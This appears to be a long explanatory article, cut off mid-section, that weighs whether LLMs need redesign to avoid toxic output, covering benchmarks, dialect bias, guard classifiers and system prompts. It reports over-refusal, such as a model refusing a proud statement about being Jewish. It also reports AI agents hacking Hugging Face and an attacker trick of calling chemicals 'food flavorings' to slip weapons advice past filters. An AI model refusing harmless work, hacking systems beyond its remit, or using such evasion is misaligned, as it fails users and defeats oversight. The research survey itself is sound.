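# Do large language models need fundamental redesign to be safe for general-purpose use?

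## Language models, toxic output and the argument for redesign

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to act as an assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Much of the text comes from the web, where people insult, threaten and demean one another, and LLMs can produce such language too. Researchers knew of this problem before chatbots became popular, and they disagree about how to solve it. Some think that further training and filters can make LLMs safe enough for general-purpose use, meaning use by anyone for tasks the developer has not specified in advance. Others, most prominently the computer scientist Yann LeCun, think that these measures will never be enough and that safe systems will have to work on different principles.

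### How an LLM is made and used

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict how likely a token is, given the text around it. Claude Shannon proposed the idea in 1949, and working versions date from the early 1980s. Recent models are much larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and learned from 570 gigabytes of text. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) put an LLM's training set at ten trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

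Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token the writer actually used. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to one, and large when p is close to zero. The software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The penalty depends only on how well the network predicted the writer's next token, regardless of whether the sentence is kind or cruel.

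To write, the model runs the same prediction in a loop. It computes probabilities for the token that follows the prompt, the software picks one and appends it, and the model predicts again from the longer text. This is autoregressive generation, and it makes the probability of a whole answer the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

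The pick usually involves chance, so one prompt can yield many different answers, unlikely ones included.

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as a web page might. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the model into a usable assistant. One part of post-training, called alignment training, aims to make the model behave as its developers intend, which includes refusing harmful requests. In a common form of alignment training, people compare or rate answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones people preferred. The assistant still produces its answer one token at a time, using parameters that pretraining set and post-training adjusted.

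Language models learn to produce insults by predicting text that contains them. Some writers on the web continue the words "your brother is full of" with "energy" or "surprises", and others with "crap". Suppose one writer in ten chooses "crap". The network then gets its lowest average penalty by giving that word a probability of 0.1. If it gave the word zero probability, the penalty would be infinite the first time a writer used it. Predicting web text well therefore includes predicting abuse at about the rate at which people write it, and a model that picks its tokens by those probabilities will continue this phrase with "crap" about one time in ten.

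Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real models in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentence openings from web text, had five models of the time (including GPT-2 and GPT-3) continue each one 25 times, and scored the results with an automated detector. When the opening was inoffensive, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 44 to 60 percent, depending on the model. Many of the harmless openings that led every model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". These percentages overstate the everyday risk, because Gehman and colleagues deliberately took half their sentences from the upper half of the toxicity scale and none of the models had gone through alignment training.

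### The argument in four premises

The case for redesign runs as follows.

1. LLMs learn toxic language along with everything else in their training text.
2. Fixes added later leave it in place.
3. What is left in place will surface too often when use is open-ended.
4. A system built differently would avoid this.

Therefore, safety in general-purpose use needs fundamental redesign.

LeCun has voiced some version of each premise, in different talks. They differ a good deal in how much support they have.

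Hardly anyone disputes that LLMs learn toxic language, though the amount of it in the training text depends on what counts as toxic. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to label three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, three web collections that developers draw on for pretraining. It labelled between 2.1 and 4.1 percent of the pages toxic, a category that includes pornography, the promotion of self-harm and guides to crime. Hate and violence alone made up 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the pages. If those pages are of average length, 0.2 percent of ten trillion tokens is still 20 billion tokens. Gehman and colleagues showed that changing the data changes the output. When they trained GPT-2 further on toxic web documents, the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 unprompted attempts rose from 33 to 93 percent. Further training on non-toxic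 documents instead lowered it to 9 percent.

The claim that later fixes leave toxic language in place is much more contentious. A surface fix is a measure added to or around a pretrained model that leaves intact what the model learned in pretraining. An output filter is clearly a surface fix. Premise 2 asserts that alignment training is one too, and its critics deny this, so settling the matter by definition would beg the question. LeCun sides with premise 2. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design and contrasted them with LLMs, whose safety comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.

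Some early evidence supports the argument for redesign. After extra training on non-toxic documents, GPT-2 still produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries for 23 percent of the inoffensive openings, down from 48 percent, and for 59 percent of the toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues wondered whether a model can ever fully forget what it learned from toxic text. But GPT-2 was a small model and the method was an early one, so we can infer little from the result about assistants that have since had far more post-training. "Leave it in place" is also ambiguous. A model may lose any tendency to produce insults unasked but keep the ability to produce them, which it probably needs to recognize insults or help a forum moderator. That ability by itself harms nobody, so the argument works only if the model also produces toxic text in use.

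Premise 3 adds this, and open-ended use matters here because developers cannot test every request in advance. Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?* reports that LeCun made a related point at Northeastern University in May 2023, saying that a few thousand paid raters could never cover all the questions people might ask and that the job would take millions of vetted volunteers. The remark concerned factual knowledge and applies only partly to toxicity, because a model has to get each fact right separately, whereas a slur is toxic in reply to almost any question. Subtler cases do depend on context. Bender and colleagues give the example of calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", a word that no list of slurs would contain. LeCun also offers a formula in which the chance of a correct answer shrinks with every token, which would apply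 to errors of any kind.

Premise 3 also needs a numerical standard for "too often"; without one, it is neither true nor false. Suppose an assistant answers a billion messages a day and one reply in a million is toxic. It then produces a thousand toxic replies a day, though the typical user may never see one. Whether that is too often depends on the choice between counting all toxic replies and counting those each user sees, and on how much a toxic reply harms the person who gets it.

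Premise 4 is a forecast about systems, most of which nobody has yet built for general use. LeCun's candidate is objective-driven AI, in which a system picks actions by minimizing a task cost subject to built-in constraints. In Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), LeCun speaks of "good hopes" that this line of work will change the blueprints of intelligent systems, so even he presents it as a hope. The argument still needs this premise, because without it the other three show at most that LLMs are unfit for general-purpose use, and the sensible response might be to use them for fewer tasks.

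A fundamental redesign changes what a system learns from, what developers train it to do, or how it produces output, rather than adding something to a finished model. LeCun wants to change all three, especially the last. In posts reproduced on a Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), he grants that training can make errors rarer but holds that a real solution requires LLMs that are fluent without being autoregressive. Cleaning up the pretraining data and keeping everything else would also be a fundamental redesign in this sense, and a far cheaper one. A reader can therefore accept the argument's conclusion but reject LeCun's version of it.

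### Who holds what

The dispute began over training data and model size. Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that models trained on huge, uncurated web collections pick up abusive language and subtler prejudice, and that nobody can properly document collections so large. They wanted developers to gather only as much text as they could document, and researchers to look beyond ever larger models. They also doubted crude filters. The filter used for C4 removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, and Bender and colleagues pointed out that this also removes some writing by gay and transgender communities, who use some of those words about themselves. Headlines on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page link the paper to Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020. Bender and colleagues asked developers to choose models and training data more carefully, but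 did not propose a new way of generating text.

LeCun turned the dispute towards architecture. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for work on the neural networks that LLMs descend from, and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which builds LLMs. In March 2023 LeCun argued against autoregressive generation in *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), a public debate at New York University. Two months later the blogger bitdribble (2023), in *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern*, recorded the claim that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic". The Harvard slides of 2024 repeat the claim and add that the fault is not fixable "without a major redesign". PPC Land reports the same wording from a seminar at New York University on September 10, 2025. The slide hardly changed over those two and a half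 years, although the models changed enormously. This could be because the fault lies in the principle of autoregressive generation, or because LeCun had stopped checking whether the claim still held.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a company that builds world models, which predict the next state of the world from its present state and a proposed action. He argues for redesign but does not warn of catastrophe. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents got out of control, including one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun called them entirely preventable and blamed poor oversight and badly designed test environments. This seems slightly inconsistent with the slides, because a better test environment is a safeguard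 around a model, and LeCun holds that safeguards cannot be enough for toxic text. The two positions may be compatible, since a test environment can limit what an agent reaches, while a chatbot's words go straight to the reader.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, reaches a similar verdict on more practical grounds. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic* (June 2026), Marcus wrote that next-token predictors "simply aren't built for safety". Marcus argues that guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop certain outputs, have so far been either too strict or too loose. Marcus sees a choice between curtailing LLMs until a better technology turns up and living with the consequences. This argument needs only the first three premises and does not depend on knowing what the better technology is.

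Companies that sell LLMs act on the opposite view. They offer the models for open-ended public use and rely on alignment training, filters and monitoring to keep the output acceptable. Mendu and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, find the problem serious but do not ask for a different kind of model. They cut 10,376 snippets of web text at the points most likely to draw harmful completions, then fed them to six pretrained models without alignment training. By their broad definition, 26.7 percent of the completions were harmful, though the test was closer to a stress test than to ordinary use. They propose a better filter for the pretraining data, one that can tell a page promoting self-harm from a page about preventing it. They had not yet trained a model on data filtered this way, so they did not know whether it would behave better.

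LeCun also predicts that LLMs will end up as one class of AI among several, a claim that people often confuse with the argument about safety. The Harvard slides compare LLMs to Wernicke's and Broca's areas, the parts of the brain that handle language, and leave planning to something else. According to Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025), LeCun went further at Davos in January 2025, predicting that more advanced systems would replace LLMs within three to five years. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he still calls LLMs useful but denies that they will lead to real intelligence.

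This claim is about what LLMs can do, and it could be true or false whether or not they still produce toxic output. An LLM that was never toxic might be very bad at steering a robot, in which case other kinds of AI would be developed alongside it. Or LLMs might still produce occasional slurs but take over most of the work because customers tolerate the slurs.

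## What toxicity is and how it is measured

To count an assistant's toxic replies, researchers need a definition of toxicity and a way to apply it to very large numbers of texts. For most of the past decade they took both from Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. The service takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *How it Works* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive someone out of the discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which evaluate LLMs with it.

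### What the definition covers

The definition requires both a manner of speaking and an effect on the reader, and the second part is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on social media, so toxic text evidently keeps some readers in the discussion. The people who labelled Perspective's training comments also had looser instructions than the published definition. They could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it seemed likely to drive people away.

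Toxicity in this sense is one of several harms, and a model can cause the others in civil language. An assistant that prefers weaker job candidates because their names sound white shows social bias, which people can often detect only by comparing hundreds of its answers. A wrong dose in a medical answer is a false statement. Clear, friendly instructions for making a nerve agent are help with a dangerous task. Hacking another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, is misaligned conduct. These harms overlap, since a racist generalization is usually false as well as insulting, but they need different tests, and doing well on one test is weak evidence of doing well on the others. Studies also define toxicity differently. Mendu and colleagues count pornography and guides to crime as toxic, so their percentages are not comparable with Perspective's.

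### Hard cases

Suppose a history teacher asks an assistant what crowds shouted at Black students during school desegregation, and the answer quotes a slur. By Jigsaw's definition the answer is not toxic, because it isn't rude to the teacher and gives the teacher no reason to leave the conversation. The same is largely true when a novelist asks for a villain's threats, since the villain is threatening another character and not the reader. A classifier that scores only the words will probably give both answers a high score. Perspective does not consider who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it also tends to flag counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose abuse.

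Reclaimed words are even harder to score. Some gay people use an old slur as a friendly name for one another, but the same sentence from a hostile stranger is an attack. A function that gives each text a single score must score both uses the same, so it gets at least one wrong, however well it is trained. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, suggest avoiding this problem in LLMs by keeping reclaimed words out of their output altogether, since a language model belongs to no group. They admit that some applications need an exception. Helping a gay novelist with dialogue would be one.

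Polite insults cause the opposite error. "They're lovely people, but you wouldn't want one as your boss" contains no rude words but demeans everyone it refers to. It arguably meets the definition because it is disrespectful, but classifiers tend to miss such sentences. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) built a test set of toxic language that had previously escaped detection and found serious gaps in Perspective across several categories. Harmless mentions of identity, by contrast, raise the score. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32 percent, while the same sentence with "a French man" scored 3 percent.

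Using human raters instead of a classifier helps only partly, because people disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Tuning a classifier to each person's judgments improved its accuracy by 86 percent on average. The size of this gain suggests that much of a general classifier's apparent error is disagreement among readers.

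### How RealToxicityPrompts scores a model

RealToxicityPrompts became the standard way to turn Perspective's scores into a grade for a model. Gehman and colleagues computed two numbers from a model's 25 continuations of each sentence opening. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all openings. The toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. The example below uses three openings with four continuations each.

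| Opening | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 0.02, 0.04, 0.31, 0.12 | 0.31 | no |
| C | 0.45, 0.20, 0.07, 0.11 | 0.45 | no |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.31 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.46, and the toxicity probability is 1/3, although only one continuation in twelve is toxic. Both numbers describe a model's worst output in a batch, so they grow with the size of the batch. If each continuation has the same independent chance p of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is

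1 − (1 − p)²⁵

which is already 40 percent when p is 2 percent.

GPT-3's toxicity probability was 0.50 with inoffensive openings and 0.87 with toxic ones, and its expected maximum toxicity was 0.52 and 0.75, respectively. By the formula, a toxicity probability of 0.50 corresponds to about 2.7 toxic continuations in a hundred. The true average must be at least that high, because some openings are riskier than others. CTRL, a Salesforce model, produced toxic text at least once for 44 percent of the inoffensive openings even when it ran in a mode that imitates Wikipedia. Gehman and colleagues also checked Perspective against their own judgment, and agreed with it on 88 percent of a sample of web documents but only 80 percent of a sample of GPT-2's output.

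These numbers are out of date, partly because the models are old and partly because Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the openings in 2023, about 10,000 that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 that had not counted as toxic now did, which roughly halved the number of toxic openings. The ranking of 37 models on the toxicity part of HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, also changed. A newer model could therefore score as less toxic than an older one without writing any differently.

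Researchers can repeat such a check only until December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. The announcement cites falling demand for a separate toxicity tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived the service's scores for 5.9 million texts, which helps with old data but can't be used to score a new model's output.

No single benchmark has become standard. The newer tools mostly replace a single toxicity score with a list of hazards or a written policy. OpenAI's moderation service sorts text into thirteen categories. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are LLMs that check a text against a policy in their prompt. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, maintains AILuminate, a broader public benchmark of AI risks with numbered versions. Hartmann and colleagues consider guard models progress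 because the user has to state what counts as a violation. But the definition then depends on who writes the policy, so scores from laboratories with different policies can't be compared. OpenAI can also change the model behind its service without changing the name, which was one of the main problems with Perspective.

### Scores and human judgment after detoxification

A toxicity classifier's mistakes matter more as a model becomes less toxic. Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and tried three ways of detoxifying it. They filtered the training text with Perspective, discarded outputs that a second classifier flagged, and steered the model's internal state away from toxic wording as it generated text. Combining all three reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 44 to 1 percent for inoffensive prompts and from 87 to 8 percent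 for toxic ones.

They then had at least three human raters judge each text in a sample of the output. The raters also found that the methods lowered average toxicity, but they disagreed with Perspective about the texts that still scored high. When the detoxification was strong, they judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be harmless. Many of these false alarms mentioned a minority group. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered text, 30 percent of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

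Part of the explanation is how the scores were normalized. Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. In such a collection, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the text is toxic. If only 2 percent of a model's output is toxic, the odds before seeing the score are 2 to 98. Multiplying them by nine gives 18 to 98, a probability of about 16 percent. If only one output in a thousand is toxic, the probability falls below 1 percent. This calculation assumes that the model's output otherwise resembles Jigsaw's collection, which it probably does not, but it shows that the rarer toxic text is, the larger the share of false alarms among the high scores.

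In a detoxified model's output, the classifier may flag text that people do not find toxic, while still missing polite insults. A developer who keeps lowering the score could end up with a model that avoids mentioning gay people but treats them no better. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lower scores would benefit readers further, and found that the filtering made the model worse at modelling text by and about minorities.

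Human ratings are the better guide, but they are imprecise. The raters' agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With agreement this low, researchers can tell a very toxic model from a fairly clean one but can hardly measure a toxicity rate of one in a million. The third premise of the redesign argument, that toxic text will surface too often in open-ended use, may depend on rates that low.

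### Bias in civil language

Toxicity tests examine one text at a time, so they cannot detect a model that insults nobody but rates some people lower than others. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues looked for such bias in 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024). They had released the study as a preprint a few months earlier, under the title *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. The method comes from sociolinguistics, where listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speaker.

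Hofmann and colleagues took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet ends with "they be feelin too real" and its translation with "they feel too real". They put each text into a frame such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. The link between an adjective and the dialect is the average, over all pairs, of

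log [ P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | Standard American English) ]

A positive value means that the dialect makes the adjective more probable. The prompts never mention race.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top five adjectives were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, the top five were all negative, including "suspicious" and "ignorant". Across the models, these covert associations were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans recorded in experiments since 1933. The models also assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of the dialect. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7 percent of cases and speakers of Standard American English in 62.1 percent. When the defendant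 was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7 percent of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8 percent for speakers of Standard American English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures are better evidence that the bias exists than of how much harm it does.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favorability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.2 to 1.0 when the group was named explicitly. For speakers of the dialect, it went from −1.1 to −1.0, a change well within random variation. GPT-3.5 differs from GPT-3 in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the feedback. Still, the result is consistent with co-author Pratyusha Ria Kalluri's view, quoted in Stanford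 HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, that companies are "playing whack-a-mole", improving only where critics have already complained.

Later studies mostly confirm the direction of the bias but differ about its size. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, short texts in both dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 were less likely to call the African American English version professional, by an average of 77 percentage points, and 18 were more likely to call it toxic, by 9 points. Many human readers would also call a casual text unprofessional, so the toxicity gap is better evidence of bias, though it rests on only 20 pairs of messages. Perspective also over-flags African American English, so replacing it with an LLM may not fix the problem.

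Törnberg also varied the names in otherwise identical biographies, and there the hiring bias was reversed. All 19 models rated people with Black-sounding names as slightly more hireable than people with white-sounding names. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected by training hard against the one form of discrimination that auditors check most often.

Other experiments found weaker effects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits. The bias was mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet alone and generally larger when they saw both tweets in a pair together, as they might when ranking job applicants. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters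 anyone can download, on judgments about tenants, neighbors and roommates. The models associated speakers of African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives, but only by 0.18 and 0.12 standard deviations. These shifts were modestly larger than the shift from a meaningless change, such as replacing a person who likes red with one who likes blue. For Nigerian Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" both became more probable, which is hard to read as a stereotype.

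Later studies have not always found the contrast between polite overt views and harsh covert ones. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found bias against dialect speakers in all ten models tested, including GPT-5 Mini, and naming the dialect made the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues often found the same for African American English in side-by-side comparisons. Both teams present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the findings may not conflict, since Hofmann and colleagues named a race and the later teams named a dialect. Developers may well have trained their models to speak well of African Americans without considering dialects such as Bavarian.

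None of this is toxic output by Jigsaw's definition, because no model insulted anyone. A model can therefore have a clean toxicity score and still show prejudice that the test was not designed to detect. That prejudice matters to the redesign argument's second premise, that later fixes leave in place what a model learned in pretraining.

### What "fixing toxicity" could mean

If people disagree about what is toxic and many cases depend on context, a developer cannot define a non-toxic model as one whose output nobody would ever call toxic. The developer can instead write down what the model must not do in a given setting and measure how often it breaks that rule. For example, a rule might let the model quote a slur in a history lesson but never aim one at the user. This makes the problem tractable, but somebody has to choose the rule. Hartmann and colleagues want the affected communities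 to take part in that choice, and want measurements to record disagreement between groups instead of averaging it away.

Another option is to let each user set their own toxicity threshold. The survey of 17,280 people suggests that this would remove much of the disagreement. Personal settings work better for insults to the user than for insults to third parties, because a user who enjoys racist jokes would set the threshold to allow them, and the people the jokes are about would have no say.

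Any such standard must also set a tolerable rate of toxic output. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on one of Google's language models, describes even one toxic suggestion in a hundred as probably a serious problem for applications. No system that converses freely could guarantee a rate of zero, whatever its design. If a user asks whether some group deserves contempt, the reply "yes" is toxic, but a list of forbidden words cannot prevent it. The system has to account for context, and its assessment will sometimes be wrong or differ from the reader's. A system limited to vetted answers to vetted questions could reach zero by its vetters' standard, but it would not be general-purpose.

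Testing also could not establish a rate of zero. If testers find no toxic reply in n randomly chosen conversations, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Three million conversations without a toxic reply would support a rate below about one in a million, provided the raters missed no toxic replies.

LeCun's objective-driven AI would face the same difficulty. A built-in constraint against toxic output needs a function that computes whether a sentence is toxic in its context. If engineers train that function on people's judgments, it will pick up their disagreements and blind spots, as Perspective did. The new architecture might enforce the constraint more strictly than alignment training can, but it would enforce the function's mistakes too. A fair comparison with LLMs would therefore have to measure how often each system breaks the same rule,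 as judged by the same raters.

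## Filters, instructions and preference training

Developers have several ways to lower the rate at which an LLM breaks such a rule. They can check text going into or out of the model, give the model written instructions, alter its choice of words, or train it further. Premise 2 of the redesign argument counts them all as later fixes that leave toxic language in place, but they range from filters that leave the model unchanged to training that alters its weights.

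### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A filter uses a classifier to estimate the probability that a text is harmful, and blocks the text if that probability exceeds a threshold. An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the LLM, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. Neither changes the LLM itself. *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, rates such tools as the most effective safeguards, though sometimes surprisingly basic ones.

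A filter that reads only the reply cannot detect when the question makes a bare "yes" toxic. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a similar problem with its filters against weapons advice when attackers got the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looked innocent on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced separate input and output filters with a classifier that reads the reply together with the request as the model writes.

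Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when toxic replies are rare. Suppose an assistant writes a million replies, of which 1 percent are toxic, and its filter catches 95 percent of the toxic ones and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest. The filter would miss 500 toxic replies and block 19,800 non-toxic ones, about twice as many as the 9,500 toxic replies it catches.

| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
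|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless replies | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |

The filter cuts the share of delivered replies that are toxic from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900, but two thirds of the replies it blocks are harmless. This is a form of over-refusal, declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how bad each error is. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, writes the average cost of a filter's errors as

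R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where π is the share of harmful texts, FA the share of harmless texts that the filter blocks, Miss the share of harmful texts that it lets through, and λ the number of wrongly blocked texts that are as bad as one missed harmful text. In the example, R is 0.0198 + 0.0005λ with the filter and 0.01λ without it, so the filter pays off if a toxic reply is more than about twice as bad as a blocked harmless one. If better training reduced toxic replies to one in 10,000, the same filter would pay off only if a toxic reply were about 210 times as bad. A safer model therefore needs a more precise filter, or none.

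### What current classifiers catch and cost

Hu compared classifiers on about 200 texts from each of seven public safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. On the six benchmarks that suited dedicated guard models, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of the harmful texts. ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. General-purpose LLMs told to act as moderators varied even more. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless texts, including a sentence about the relief of coming out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 percent of the harmless texts but missed 54 percent of the harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The newer gpt-5.4-mini missed 19 percent of the harmful texts and flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones. Several of the benchmarks contain deliberately difficult cases,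 so error rates in ordinary traffic are probably lower.

The same guard can do well on one kind of text and badly on another. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked over 98 percent of harmful medical queries, while wrongly blocking 6.4 and 1.3 percent of the harmless ones, respectively. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46 percent of the harmful queries. Blocking also kept the LLM from explaining why a request was dangerous, which would have been more useful to a patient than a stock refusal.

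How well a guard classifier detects harmful prompts can depend heavily on the harmless prompts it is tested against. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) set each guard's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts. ShieldGemma then caught 80 to 95 percent of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were ordinary instructions, but only 15 to 31 percent when the harmless ones sounded dangerous. Another guard, WildGuard, caught at least 97.5 percent in both cases, so not all classifiers have this weakness.

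A separate guard model took 50 to 90 milliseconds per check in that study. A probe, a small classifier that reads the LLM's own internal activity, added about 4 milliseconds. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe to screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. Their system used a fortieth of the computing that their exchange classifier needed alone, and it flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which refused an additional 0.38 percent of conversations and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. At 0.05 percent, the filter in the example would block about 500 replies in a million instead of 29,300. But Anthropic's filter screens for weapons advice, a much narrower category than toxicity, and a toxicity filter that blocked so little would probably miss many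 toxic replies.

### Over-refusal in the model itself

Alignment training can make a model refuse harmless requests even without a filter. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Refusal rates ranged from 0.26 percent for DeepSeek-R1-7B to 40.7 percent for Airavata-7B, an Indian model. On another test, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to "I love my people and I am proud to be Jewish" on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

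Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. Airavata complied with 11.7 percent of the harmful prompts despite its many refusals, while Qwen-2.5-7B made each error less than 1 percent of the time. The two LLMs that judged the replies often disagreed about which were harmful, so the exact correlation is uncertain. Still, at least for the prompts in this test, Qwen's result is hard to reconcile with Marcus's view that guardrails are always either too strict or too loose.

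Over-refusal can also be rare overall but common in a particular field. According to *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a review of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive topics. On the leaderboard of *RefusalBench*, a test of prompts about biological research, the same model refused 33 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 4 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The accompanying paper, *RefusalBench* (2026), counts replies removed by the provider's filter as refusals, so the 33 percent may come partly from filters around Claude rather than Claude itself.

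Developers can also train models against over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives answers to harmless prompts one reward for being helpful and another for not being refusals. It grades replies from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a refusal that scolds the user or ends the conversation. A reply that declines the exact request but offers a useful alternative gets a 2, though many users would hardly count it as a refusal.

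### Instructions, steering and repeated drafts

The easiest fix is to tell the model what not to do. Developers write a system prompt, a text placed before the user's first message, which the model takes into account when predicting every token. An instruction not to insult anyone makes insults less probable because the model learned to follow instructions during post-training. The parameters stay the same, and the effect ends when someone removes the prompt.

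Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that safety instructions in the Claude website's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did with no system prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did, and that the instructions again helped. Some of the safety on the website therefore comes from instructions that other companies building on these models would have to supply themselves.

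Elon Musk's company xAI also changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok after it produced antisemitic posts in the summer of 2025. Full Fact objected that changing prompts without changing the training data would alter Grok's style but nothing fundamental.

Steering changes the probabilities of words as the model writes. Two methods from around 2020 show how. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to nudge the LLM's internal state away from toxic wording before each token. GeDi leaves the internal state alone and multiplies the LLM's probability for each possible next token by a smaller model's estimate that the text will stay non-toxic:

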